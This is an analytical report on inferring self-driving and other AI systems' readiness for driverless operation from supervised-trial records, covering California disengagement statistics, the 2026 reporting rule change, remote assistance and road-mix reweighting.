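# Estimating AI systems' readiness for unsupervised operation from records of supervised trials

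## What supervised trials record and what readiness means

Companies that develop self-driving cars test them on public roads with a safety driver, who watches from behind the wheel and takes over when something looks wrong. The companies count the takeovers, regulators publish the counts, and people inside and outside the industry read them as a measure of how close a car is to driving without a safety driver. People supervise other AI systems in much the same way. A programmer watches a software agent and stops it when it goes wrong, and a doctor reviews an AI system's diagnosis before acting on it. A *supervised trial* is operation in the real setting with a human, the *supervisor*, who can take over or reject the output. The hope is to learn from such trials how the system would perform unsupervised before anyone removes the supervisor.

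When a delivery van edges out of a driveway in front of a test car in San Francisco, the safety driver may brake before the car has slowed, switching off its automated mode. If the company decides that safety required the takeover, it has to report the event to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV's form, the *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* (2020), has one row per event. Each row records the date (but not the time of day), the vehicle's identification number, whether the car can operate without a driver, whether a driver was present, who or what switched off the automated mode, the type of road, and a description of the facts behind the switch. A second table lists each vehicle's monthly miles in automated mode.

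The form has no column for what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over. It might have braked by itself a moment later, or it might have hit the van, and the row would look the same. Yet the legal definition depends on what would have happened. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a takeover by the driver counts when "the safe operation of the vehicle requires" it. Someone at the company therefore has to judge what the car would have done, but the description on the form hints at that judgment at most. The published data also do not identify the underlying technical cause, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out, although an investigator with access to the vehicle's logs could work it out. A developer can therefore learn much more from a takeover than the public can.

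### Interventions, harm and readiness

An *intervention* is any act by which the supervisor stops, corrects or replaces the system while it is acting. The driver who brakes for the van intervenes, and so does a programmer who halts a software agent partway through a task. Self-driving companies instead count *disengagements*, which are switches from automated to human driving that either the driver or the car's own software can start. An *override* comes earlier, when a reviewer rejects or changes the system's proposal before it takes effect. For example, a doctor may correct a diagnosis before it reaches the patient. The original proposal stays on file after an override, so someone can compare it with how the case turned out. After the driver brakes, there is no similar record of what the test car would have done in the next few seconds.

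An intervention is a *precautionary intervention* if no harm would have followed without it, and many probably are. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) summarizes an earlier study of California's reports up to November 2018, which found that test drivers had started 80 percent of the disengagements because a maneuver made them uncomfortable or they did not trust the car enough to wait. That figure describes the drivers' motives and doesn't measure how many interventions were precautionary, since a nervous driver who takes over early may still have prevented a crash.

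A count of interventions means little without the *exposure*, the amount and kind of operation over which they occurred. A car that needs twenty takeovers in a thousand miles is very different from one that needs twenty in a million. The kind of mile also matters, because driving on city streets tests different abilities than driving on an empty highway.

Developers and regulators want to know the *unsupervised harm rate*, the rate of harmful events per unit of exposure that would occur with no supervisor. No supervised trial measures it directly, because the supervisor is there to prevent harm.

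*Readiness* means that a system's unsupervised harm rate is below a stated limit, with stated confidence, in a stated setting. A closely related idea in engineering is reliability, which *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) defines as a system's ability to perform its intended function consistently, without failure, over a specified period and under specified conditions. The analyst decides what counts as a failure. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) models disengagements as recurring events for each test vehicle, and in work of this kind the disengagement itself is the failure. For readiness, the event has to be a harm, because a car that hands control to its driver at a confusing junction has failed at its task but may not have put anyone in danger.

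The words "in a stated setting" matter because a system can be ready for one setting and not another. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, from California's freeways because its driverless cars kept entering active construction zones. The DMV judged the cars an imminent hazard on freeways but still fit to drive alone on surface streets, where Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reported that the company's ride service continued. Waymo also stopped using freeways in the rest of the country. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that its cars had until then driven on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas.

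### California's figures for 2025

Holders of California testing permits drove more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026). The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog (2026) extracted the totals for Waymo, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, and Nuro, which supplies the driving system for a planned Uber robotaxi. The calculation for the table's last column is explained below the table.

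| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95% interval (miles per disengagement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | about 39,000 to 99,000 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | about 16,600 to 22,400 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | about 570 to 735 |

Even if nothing about a car or its routes changed, the number of disengagements would differ from one year to the next by luck. To say how much, one needs a model, and the usual one for counts of events is the Poisson distribution. It assumes that events arrive at a constant rate, λ per mile, and that one event makes another neither more nor less likely. Over M miles the expected number of events is λM, and the probability of seeing exactly k of them is

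P(k) = e^(−λM) (λM)^k / k!

The best estimate of λ is the count divided by the miles. For Zoox that is 20 / 1,213,646, or about 1.6 disengagements per 100,000 miles.

The 95% interval covers the true rates that could plausibly have produced Zoox's count of 20 disengagements. If the expected number over Zoox's mileage had been 30.9, a count of 20 or lower would have occurred only 2.5 percent of the time. If the expected number had been 12.2, a count of 20 or higher would have been equally rare. Dividing 1,213,646 miles by these two limits gives an interval of roughly 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement. The interval is wide because 20 is a small count. Waymo's rate is much more precise because it is based on 174 events.

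The Poisson interval accounts only for chance variation in the count, and its accuracy depends on the rate being constant. Nuro reported 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles in 2024, or one every 2,044 miles, and 244 disengagements in 2025. If the rate had been the same in both years, about 149 of the 347 disengagements would have occurred in 2025, and 244 is too far above that to be chance. The software, the routes or the instructions to drivers may have changed; the annual totals are consistent with any of these. The interval is also too narrow when disengagements cluster, because events such as six takeovers in a week at one awkward construction site are not independent.

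### Why the ranking does not show which car is nearest to driving alone

The three intervals in the table do not overlap, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the order of the companies. Zoox's test cars went further between reported disengagements than Waymo's, which might suggest that Zoox was nearer to operating without a driver.

Waymo was already doing so, and by its own count its cars had covered 170.7 million miles with no human driver through December 2025. Hardly any of this appears in the table, because California does not require disengagement reports for driving under a deployment permit, the permit for commercial service. According to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*, by September 2025 driverless taxis in the state, all of them Waymo's, were carrying passengers for nearly five million miles a month, more than Waymo's test cars drove in the whole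 reporting year. A company in this position may well use its test cars for whatever its service cannot yet handle, such as new areas or new software, and its test record would then look worse than its service. The California DMV cautions that it did not design the reports for comparing companies, and it has been moving to replace them with other measures.

Waymo's disengagement rate was about 3.2 times Zoox's, but even if the miles were alike, Waymo's cars could have had the lower unsupervised harm rate. This would be true if, for example, half of Zoox's takeovers prevented some harm but only a tenth of Waymo's did. Nobody outside the companies knows these proportions, and differences in how cautious the drivers were could easily produce a roughly threefold difference in disengagement rates.

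Nuro's rate was 94 times Zoox's, and differences in drivers and routes would have to be extreme to account for all of that gap. The figures are weak evidence about companies whose rates are fairly close, and somewhat better evidence when the gap is very large.

### From a count to a claim of readiness

Getting from a record of takeovers to a claim about readiness takes five steps.

1. Count the events. Somebody has to decide which takeovers qualify, and the total depends on that decision.
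2. Measure the exposure. California's form gives the road type for each disengagement but not for the miles, so an outsider cannot compute separate rates for freeways and city streets from it.
3. Estimate the outcomes that the supervisor prevented. Each intervention gets a probability, p, that harm would have followed without it. Add up these probabilities, add the harmful events that happened despite the supervisor, and divide by the exposure. The result is an estimate of the unsupervised harm rate.
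4. Compare that estimate with a limit, at a stated level of confidence.
5. If the system does not meet the limit, project forward from the trend to a date when it might.

The estimated rate at which Zoox's cars would have caused harm without drivers depends heavily on p, the share of takeovers that prevented harm. If one takeover in a hundred prevented harm, the cars would have caused harm about once in 6 million miles on their own. If one in two did, they would have caused harm about once in 121,000 miles. Both figures exclude any crashes that happened despite the drivers.

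If the limit were one harmful event per million miles, a figure chosen only for illustration, Zoox would pass comfortably with p at one in a hundred, since even the high end of the 95% interval for its disengagement rate gives one event in 3.9 million miles. With p at one in two, it would miss the limit by a factor of eight. The same 20 rows on the form are consistent with both results. More test miles would not decide between them, because they would narrow the interval around the disengagement rate without reducing the uncertainty about p.

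If a system's harm rate is eight times the threshold for readiness and halves every year, the system would be ready in about three years. But the rate may not keep halving, and Nuro's disengagement rate tripled in the latest year.

People who cite disengagement figures in public often judge the technology directly from the count. Consumer Watchdog called Nuro's technology "unproven" based on its 646 miles per disengagement and its low mileage. This is fair as a statement about the burden of proof, because a record of 244 takeovers in 157,561 test miles over a year does not show that the car can manage alone. But the rate does not show that the car would be dangerous alone either, because it does not include what the takeovers prevented.

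### What "unsupervised" still includes

*Unsupervised operation* means that no human is watching continuously and ready to step in, though people may still be involved. The California DMV (2026) expects a test driver to monitor the road, supervise the system and be able to take over immediately. When that driver leaves the car, people usually still help, but in a different and much looser way.

Waymo's remote assistants answer questions that a car sends when it is unsure how to proceed. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that they do not monitor the cars continuously and that the driving software can accept or reject their advice. In February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars. Assistants working this way could not do a safety driver's job. Arrangements differ between companies. Tesla told the office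 of US Senator Edward Markey that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, which is close to being a driver.

Markey's office questioned seven companies and published their answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. All seven use remote helpers and refused to disclose how often the helpers step in. The public record is therefore less complete for driverless service than for supervised testing. Anyone can look up both the takeovers and the miles for supervised testing in California. For its driverless service, Waymo publishes the miles, over four million a week in early 2026, but not the number of help requests from its cars.

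The unsupervised harm rate used to define readiness covers the car together with whatever remote help it has. Remote help can prevent harm, but it can also go wrong. Several companies told Markey's office that a car that cannot reach its helpers in time will typically pull over. This works only if the car can find a safe place to stop by itself. Federal investigators found that one Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Such an error counts toward the unsupervised harm rate just as a software mistake does, so anyone who claims that a system is ready has to state how much remote help they are assuming.

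## What counts as an intervention and who reports it

A takeover enters California's public record only if the company operating the car decides that it meets the legal definition of a reportable event. The car's computer logs the switch to manual driving along with the sensor data, and someone at the company later checks the log against that definition. Events that do not meet it stay in the company's files, and neither the DMV nor the public has a routine way of learning about them.

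The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reproduces the two-part definition of a disengagement that companies applied until 2026. A disengagement was a switch out of autonomous mode "when a failure of the autonomous technology is detected", or when safety required the driver to "take immediate manual control". Both parts left companies a lot of room for judgment. Software that mistakes a plastic bag for a rock and brakes hard has made an error, but a company could reasonably argue either way about whether the technology failed. The second part depended on the company's guess about what the car would have done next.

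The California DMV did not describe its own rule consistently. When it released the 2025 figures, it explained a disengagement as a takeover due to a technology failure "or other concern", which is wider than the legal text. Two months later, the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) for abolishing the reports described the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". On that reading, a driver who switched to manual to go to lunch had to report it, although the legal definition did not require this.

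The companies' filings varied at least as much. The law firm Fenwick (2020) compared their wording and found that Toyota's research institute had described almost all of its events as "Safety Driver proactive disengagement", which could cover any takeover. Pony.ai, a robotaxi developer, described each event in detail. Several companies wrote "perception discrepancy" where the parts supplier Valeo wrote "false detection of object", and the first phrase may not have had a settled meaning. Others listed "planned" disengagements. These might have been deliberate tests with an artificial fault, or the software might have been so immature that the company expected to take over. One San Francisco company's events all appeared to be precautionary, so under a strict reading of the definition, some may not have belonged in the record.

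Differences in classification alone could account for a gap as large as the one between Zoox and Waymo in 2025. If Zoox had reported one in five takeovers and Waymo three in five, drivers at both companies would have been taking over about once every 12,000 miles, even though the published figures differ by a factor of 3.2. There is no evidence for shares like these, but no public information rules them out.

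### Takeovers the car starts and takeovers the driver starts

Some disengagements start when the car's software detects a dead sensor, or can't determine the car's location, and hands control to the driver. These events leave little room for dispute because the software logs the fault itself. They are also the easier kind to handle without a driver, since a car that has detected a fault can try to pull over.

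When the driver takes over without being asked, either the driver was too cautious or the software was making a mistake it had not noticed. The second possibility is the worrying one for readiness because, with no driver in the car, nothing in the software would prompt it to stop or call for help. A company estimating the unsupervised harm rate should therefore look hardest at driver-started events. These are also the events whose recording depends most on the company's own judgment.

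Handovers that the car starts can still cause harm. In October 2021 the driving system of a Pony.ai test car shut itself down, and within 2.5 seconds the car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. The California State Assembly recounts the federal finding that the system probably shut down because a diagnostic check wrongly treated a trivial rounding difference as evidence that the car was in the wrong place. A count of car-started handovers mixes cases like this one, where the shutdown caused the harm, with cases where the software correctly detected that it had reached its limits. A car that hands over often as a precaution may be safer unsupervised than one that rarely detects its own faults.

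A takeover may be precautionary whether the driver or the car started it. A driver may take the wheel without good reason, and a car may hand over control because of a faulty reading that would have corrected itself.

### The rule change of April 2026

The California DMV's April 2025 draft rules kept disengagement reports, and the companies objected. By December 2025 the department had agreed to drop them, as its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* explains. It adopted the final rules on April 28, 2026.

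The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies to report, instead of disengagements, each time a test driver takes over in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving, including steering, braking, watching the road and planning maneuvers. A system failure is a "malfunction", in the driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that leaves the system unable to do its share of the driving reliably "on a sustained basis". The definition also covers situations where the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited".

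Companies argued that drivers often switch off the automated mode for discretionary or routine reasons unrelated to a failure, and the California DMV accepted this. The companies also argued that counting these events was burdensome and less closely connected to safety than counting failures would be. The department concluded that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and that the new measure would reflect actual performance problems instead of "conservative safety practices".

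This argument is partly sound. If a company looks worse whenever a driver takes over as a precaution, it has a reason to tell drivers to wait a little longer, which makes testing more dangerous. But the DMV narrowed the set of events that companies have to report. It could instead have dealt with routine switches by enforcing the old definition, which already excluded them. It could also have kept every takeover in the record and added a column for the reason.

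San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA (2025), objected before the rules were final. It did not necessarily oppose replacing disengagement reports, but it called the new term "entirely subjective" and perhaps even more problematic than the old one. It asked to see the reporting template and the data dictionary defining each field, which the DMV had not made public, and said two weeks was too short to assess the changes. Consumer advocates attended the public hearing in June 2025, but the replacement measure did not appear in a draft until half a year later. Consumer groups lose a source of data under the new rules, since Consumer Watchdog's comparison of Zoox, Waymo and Nuro relied on the reports that the DMV has now abolished.

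### Which takeovers may disappear

Whether a takeover is recorded now depends on its cause, which may have little to do with how dangerous the situation was. The table shows how the wording of both rules applies to five cases.

| What happened | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor fails and the car hands over to the driver | Report | Report |
| A sensor fails and the driver takes over, but a simulation shows that the car would have stopped safely | Report | Report |
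| The car sees a van, wrongly predicts that it will wait, and the driver brakes | Report, if the company judges that safety required it | Report only if the company considers the bad prediction a malfunction |
| The car drives normally past a school and the driver takes over to be careful | Probably no report | No report |
| The driver switches to manual at the end of a shift | No report | No report |

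The van case is hard to classify. Every sensor worked, and the software ran without an error and did what its designers had trained it to do, but it made a wrong prediction. Engineers would ordinarily call that a design weakness, not a malfunction, and a company could leave the takeover out of its report on that ground. The company could also argue that a single wrong prediction did not stop the system from driving reliably "on a sustained basis".

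There are also good arguments for the wider reading, and the company chooses which of the two to use. Predicting what a van will do is part of the driving task, so a car that gets it wrong has arguably performed the task in a degraded way. On the new report, companies can give the actions of other road users, weather or construction as the cause, which would be odd if only broken parts and crashed programs counted.

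For permit applications, the same rules distinguish a system that breaks down from one that judges badly, but the takeover reports have no matching categories. An applicant has to describe its safety case, the structured argument that its cars are safe enough, and the California DMV wants it to include evidence on both "functional safety" and "safety of the intended function". Functional safety is protection against faults. Safety of the intended function concerns hazards from a system that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation.

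This matters for estimating readiness because bad judgment may well be more dangerous than broken equipment. A car can slow down when it detects a dead sensor, but it keeps going when it confidently misjudges a van. Waymo's driverless cars may have had no broken parts when they drove into freeway construction zones. If a test driver steers away from such a zone, the company has to decide whether the driver was responding to a malfunction. The new record may therefore be missing some of the takeovers that count most toward the unsupervised harm rate.

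The new rule requires companies to report system failures "irrespective of the results of simulations", so they can no longer leave one out because a simulation predicted that nothing bad would have happened. But this applies only after the company has decided that there was a system failure.

### When the new reports start and what happens to the old series

The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives April 28, 2026 as the rules' effective date. The reporting duty for test cars began 120 days later, on August 26. Companies file monthly, around the middle of the following month, so the first reports were due in mid-September at the earliest.

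The last annual disengagement reports cover testing through the end of November 2025. For almost nine months after that, companies tested on public roads without having to file any regular report of takeovers. The only exception is that a company applying to test without a driver has to list its system failures from the year before the application.

Nobody can continue the old series from the new reports. Suppose a company's drivers take over 100 times in a million miles for reasons the old rule covered, and 30 of those takeovers follow a malfunction. The company would report one event every 10,000 miles under the old rule and about one every 33,000 under the new one. A chart joining the two series would show a threefold improvement even if the car had not changed. To connect the series, companies would need to classify the same takeovers under both definitions for, say, a year. The rules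 do not require this, but a company that kept its logs could still do it.

The new reports give the time of day and the location to within about ten meters, neither of which the old form had. Monthly reports also let readers spot a change sooner than annual ones. But the required fields for a system failure leave out two items from the old form, the vehicle's identification number and who started the takeover. Without the second, a reader can no longer tell whether the car requested the takeover or the driver noticed the problem first.

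### What a published rate rewards

The rate that a company publishes is the product of two numbers:

reported rate = takeovers per mile × share of takeovers the company considers reportable

The published takeover rate falls if better software reduces the number of takeovers, but it also falls if the company classifies fewer of them as reportable, and the rate alone doesn't show which happened. If a car never improves but the share of its takeovers that the company reports falls by a fifth each year, the published rate almost halves in three years. This can happen without anyone lying, because engineers who review thousands of borderline events at a company that would like a low rate may drift toward classifying fewer of them as reportable.

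Companies can also change the first number without improving the car. They can test on easy roads or save difficult tests for other states, which in 2020 had almost no reporting requirements. Fenwick noted that some people in the industry had accused competitors of making their test miles easier over time to make the figures look like progress. The firm also pointed out that a test likely to produce many takeovers makes a company look less ready, even if that test would improve the car most.

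Under the 2026 rules, a company that wants to test without a driver must give the DMV its total number of system failures for the past year, along with proof of a minimum test mileage. The number is now part of the case for the permit, and the applicant decides which events to count. The DMV can demand video and sensor data from the 30 seconds before a system failure, but only if it knows the failure happened. Unlike a crash, a takeover that prevents one usually has no witnesses outside the company. Volunteers who log interventions in their own Teslas don't have this conflict of interest, though their data have other problems.

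The DMV has also written a rule that leaves less room for judgment. It now requires reports of hard braking by a test car's automated system. Braking counts as hard if it exceeds 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second and reduces the car's speed by at least 3 meters per second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or higher. The car's computer can apply this test without human interpretation, but the rule misses a lot. The SFMTA pointed out that San Francisco, where most of the state's automated driving had taken place, has virtually no roads with such a limit apart from freeways. And because only the automated system's own braking counts, a safety driver who brakes for the van does not trigger a report under this rule either.

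### The missing record of remote help

Once the safety driver is gone, some situations that used to end in a takeover end in a request for remote help. A company's public count of takeovers can therefore fall to zero while people still help its cars through difficult spots many times a day. The seven companies that answered the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey in 2026 did not disclose how often their cars request this help. According to Gadget Review's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse To Say How Often Their “Self‑Driving” Cars Actually Need*, they called the figure confidential business information, and Waymo said that improvements had "materially reduced" its requests. Without the figure, outsiders can't check Waymo's claim or work out how much remote help the cars still receive.

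Markey's office argued that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. The companies replied that their cars can drive safely without help and will ignore dangerous advice. A count of requests would not settle this disagreement because, as with takeovers, many may be precautionary. A car might ask about a parked truck that it would have passed correctly anyway. It would be much more useful to know how often the human's answer changed what the car did. That may be easier to find out for requests than for takeovers. Markey's office describes the help as including approvals, so in at least some cases the car has already proposed an action, and a log could show whether the human agreed.

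Under California's new rules, the safety case for driverless testing has to cover what triggers a request for help, how quickly remote assistants respond and how long the signal takes to travel, but it does not have to state the number of requests. The California DMV at first wanted to require a permit for every remote assistant, according to its *Initial Statement of Reasons*. It dropped the idea after companies argued that assistants do not drive and that staff turnover would make permits a burden. Even that proposal did not address how often assistants helped.

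Companies must report a driverless car's *immobilization*, which is a stop in an active travel lane that ends with someone retrieving the car or a human driving it, on the spot or remotely. The SFMTA warned in a letter that a car waiting for a remote assistant might not count, even if it blocked the street for half an hour, because the company could argue that the car was still able to continue. Two days later, during a power outage on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars in San Francisco stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. The cars eventually completed their trips. Under the new definition, a stop may not count as an immobilization if an assistant's advice got the car going again, so it is unclear how many of the 1,593 stops a company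 would have to report.

### What a usable record would contain

Most of what an outsider would need is probably in the companies' logs already. For each takeover, a usable record would include:

- **The event itself, whatever its cause.** Companies would list every takeover and put their own classification in a separate column. Readers who preferred a wider or narrower definition could then recount, and a change in the legal definition would not break the series.
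- **Who started it.** A California bill from 2024, whose text LegiScan reproduces, would have made companies name the automated system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger.
- **The vehicle and its software version.** The DMV collects the software version when a company registers a test car, but the reports of system failures do not include it. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether takeovers jumped after an update.
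- **The driver's reason, in the driver's words.** The driver should give it straight away, before anyone has run a simulation or discussed how to classify the event.
- **What the car had detected and what it was about to do.** Any serious estimate of whether harm would have followed starts from this.

Requests for remote help would need the same details, plus the assistant's answer. Companies would object to publishing some of this, and descriptions of what a car had detected could reveal how its software works. A regulator could hold the detailed logs and publish only the counts.

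Someone outside the company would also have to check the classification, but they would only need to review a random sample. Suppose a company reports 100 takeovers in a year and sets aside 2,000 others as routine. An auditor picks 200 of the 2,000 at random, looks at the logs, and finds that 10 should have been reported. That is 5 percent of the sample, which suggests that about 100 of the 2,000 should have been reported and that the true count is roughly double the published one.

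## Measuring exposure: miles, roads and tasks

After correcting a company's count of takeovers, an auditor still has to divide it by the amount of driving it covers, usually measured in miles. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that a disengagement rate reflects both the system's behavior and the conditions in which the company tested it.

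### How the mix of roads changes a rate

Suppose a car needs one intervention per 20,000 miles on highways and one per 2,000 miles in cities. If it drives 100,000 miles, 80 percent of them on highways, it needs 4 interventions on highways and 10 in cities, or about one every 7,100 miles. If only 20 percent are on highways, it needs 1 on highways and 40 in cities, or about one every 2,400 miles. The overall intervention rate is about three times higher in the second case, even though the car performs the same on each type of road.

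An analyst can use the same arithmetic, called reweighting, to predict the rate in a planned service from a trial with a different mix of roads:

rate in the planned service = Σ wᵢ × rᵢ

Here rᵢ is the interventions per mile that the trial recorded on road type i, and wᵢ is the share of the service's miles that will be on that type. The types can also account for weather and time of day, such as city streets at night in the rain. The formula averages interventions per mile. Averaging miles per intervention instead would wrongly give 16,400 miles per intervention for the mix with 80 percent highway, when the correct figure is 7,100.

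Reweighting requires both the events and the miles for each road type, and California's old reports gave only the events. Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban (2025), in *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, analyzed about 39,000 of the state's disengagements and found that 82 percent happened on streets and 18 percent on highways. This split would suggest that streets are harder only if the cars drove less than 82 percent of their miles there, since at 82 percent the two rates are equal. If they drove half their miles on streets, the street rate was about 4.6 times the highway rate, and if they drove 95 percent there, the highway rate was about four times the street rate.

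Crash data have the same gap, because the federal file of crashes involving automated cars does not record miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) therefore derived them from totals Waymo had announced. Waymo now breaks its driverless miles down by city. Of 271.3 million miles through June 2026, its cars drove 92 million in Phoenix and fewer than 9 million in Atlanta. The breakdown is much more useful than a single total, though a city's figure can still mix freeways with back streets.

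*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the kinds of crashes that automated cars and human drivers have, after reweighting the human crashes to reflect where automated cars operate. This method doesn't require the missing mileage data, so it can cover every company that files crash reports. But it cannot show how often the cars crash. A company whose cars crashed twice as often, with the same mix of crashes, would get the same result.

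### When reweighting fails

Reweighting cannot estimate the intervention rate in conditions that the trial never included. Suppose the planned service will drive 20 percent of its miles on highways, 75 percent on clear city streets and 5 percent on city streets in snow, but the trial took place only in dry weather. If snow makes no difference, the service will need one intervention every 2,400 miles. If the car needs help every 100 miles in snow, the service will need one every 1,100 miles, and more than half of all interventions will happen in snow. More dry miles would not narrow this range. An analyst who drops the snow and scales the other shares up to 100 percent is in effect assuming that snow is as difficult as the average of the other conditions.

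The developer can test in snow, exclude snow from the operating domain, or borrow evidence from similar conditions. The insurance study *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* borrows evidence between places. It divides seven cities into 5,239 small areas and compares them by road network, population and past fatal crashes. This seems reasonable for extending a service to another neighborhood with the same kind of streets, but it is much weaker when the new difficulty isn't among the features compared. For example, a construction zone on a freeway doesn't change the mapped road layout or the population nearby, and construction zones are where Waymo's cars went wrong in 2026.

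Reweighting can also fail when the road types are too broad. If "city" covers both quiet residential streets and downtown, and the trial's city miles were mostly residential, the formula will apply the residential rate to downtown. Splitting the types more finely helps up to a point, but a trial with 40 interventions and 20 road types averages only two interventions per type, and rates based on two events are very uncertain.

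The formula also assumes that supervisors were equally cautious everywhere. If drivers are more nervous downtown and take over earlier there, downtown will look harder for the car than it is.

### Hard stretches that the supervisor drives

A supervisor who switches the system off before a difficult stretch removes that stretch from the exposure. *Defining Progress in 2020* (Urmson, 2020) describes what the self-driving developer Aurora called "policy disengagements", in which its drivers deliberately took over before any situation that the software had not yet learned to handle. These situations once included unprotected left turns, where a car has to find a gap in oncoming traffic.

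Avoidance of this kind can greatly distort a rate. For example, a driver might always take the last half mile of a 10-mile route by hand because it is awkward. Over 1,000 trips, the system drives 9,500 miles and needs one intervention. On the last half mile it would have needed help on one trip in ten, so driving the whole route would have taken 101 interventions, or one every 99 miles. Counting the 1,000 planned takeovers as interventions does not fix the problem, because they show only where the driver chose to switch the system off.

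Aurora's drivers stopped taking over before unprotected left turns once the company judged that the software could handle them. From then on, any mistake the software made during a turn could lead to an intervention. A company that doesn't count planned takeovers could therefore see its intervention rate get worse even though its software has improved.

Car owners also avoid using driver assistance on hard stretches, even when no policy tells them to. Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and follows a route while the owner watches the road. Tesla acknowledges in *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, that its fleet-wide figures do not control for weather, time of day, traffic or the complexity of the situation, and that these may influence where drivers switch FSD on. For example, an owner who always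 drives manually in snow adds no snowy miles to the FSD record.

One way to detect avoidance is to look at the miles people drove by hand in the same cars. Urmson (2020), in *Aurora's 2019 California DMV Disengagement Report*, reports that the company's cars covered 39,729 miles on California's public roads, 26,300 of them driven by hand. Much of that manual driving may have been for data collection. An outsider could distinguish data collection from avoidance with a log showing where drivers switched the system off and where they never switched it on.

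### Harder tests, newer software

Developers often look for difficult roads because they learn more there. In 2019 Aurora's cars encountered about three times as many vehicles per mile as in 2018, and nearly ten times as many pedestrians. The company reported 10.6 disengagements per 1,000 automated miles, down from 11.5 the year before. Disengagements per mile fell by only about 8 percent, but disengagements per vehicle encountered fell by about 70 percent, and per pedestrian by about 90 percent.

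None of these units suits every kind of event. Many takeovers, for example, have nothing to do with pedestrians. It makes more sense to match the unit to the hazard, counting left-turn errors per left turn attempted and drifts out of lane per mile. Software agents cover no miles, so their developers have to count tasks of a stated difficulty. The figures on how difficult Aurora's driving became also come from the company itself, and the California reports contain nothing to check them against.

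Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Kyle Vogt, then head of General Motors' self-driving company Cruise, told reporters that testing in San Francisco exposed Cruise's cars to challenging situations more often, according to Government Technology. Waymo began in easier places, as Crowe (2021) noted in *How Waymo handles autonomous driving in SF*. Differences between the two companies' disengagement rates in those years therefore partly reflected the cities where they tested.

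Software changes during a trial as well, so a total for the whole trial mixes better and worse versions. Suppose an early build needs an intervention every 100 miles and a later one every 400, and each drives 1,000 miles. Together they average 160 miles per intervention. If the next version averages 480, it looks three times as good when compared with the pooled average, but it is only 20 percent better than the build it replaces.

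Electrek (2025) calculated that Tesla's FSD improved 2.7-fold between versions 12.5 and 13, from 183 to 489 miles per necessary disengagement. But the total for version 12.5 included highway miles from before late September 2024, when Tesla replaced its hand-written highway rules with a neural network (Fortune, 2025). Part of the apparent gain from version 13 therefore came from a change Tesla had made during version 12.5.

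Pooling data from different companies can be even more misleading. The California disengagements that Kohanpour and colleagues studied averaged about one every 360 miles. Toyota's research institute accounted for nearly a quarter of them but drove only about 46,000 of the 14 million miles. If Toyota had stopped testing, the statewide disengagement rate would have fallen by almost a quarter, even with no change to any company's cars.

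### The volunteer record of Tesla's software

Tesla does not publish how often FSD owners take over. The best public substitute is the FSD Community Tracker, a dashboard where volunteers record their own drives. Hetzner (2025), in *'Elon is gambling'*, reports that Elias Martinez, one of the first FSD testers, runs it and that drivers log problems on the car's screen as they happen. Each week the site recognizes its top contributors, which has turned logging into a friendly competition. If miles count toward this recognition, the competition could favor long, easy highway drives.

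The volunteers class a disengagement as *critical* if it was for safety, such as avoiding an accident, stopping the car from running a red light, or getting it off the wrong side of the road. Disengaging because the car is in the wrong lane or to let another driver in is non-critical. The tracker uses "intervention" more narrowly than this report does, only for smaller acts that leave the system on, such as a tap on the accelerator. A critical disengagement is closer to a prevented harm than an ordinary takeover is, but stopping the car from running a red light at an empty junction would also count as critical, even though running it would probably hurt nobody.

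In July 2025 the tracker showed about one critical disengagement every 340 miles for version 13.2.9, the latest at the time, over city and highway driving combined. Electrek reported 40,000 recorded miles for that version, which implies roughly 120 critical disengagements and a 95% interval of about 280 to 410 miles per disengagement. This interval is probably too narrow, because a few volunteers may have driven many of the miles on the same daily routes.

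Early figures for a new version are much less certain. The tracker showed 723 highway miles per disengagement for version 13 when it had about 8,000 miles of data, and 624 when the mileage had almost doubled. The first figure was based on at most 11 highway disengagements, so a change of this size could easily be chance, although Electrek wrote that performance had gone down.

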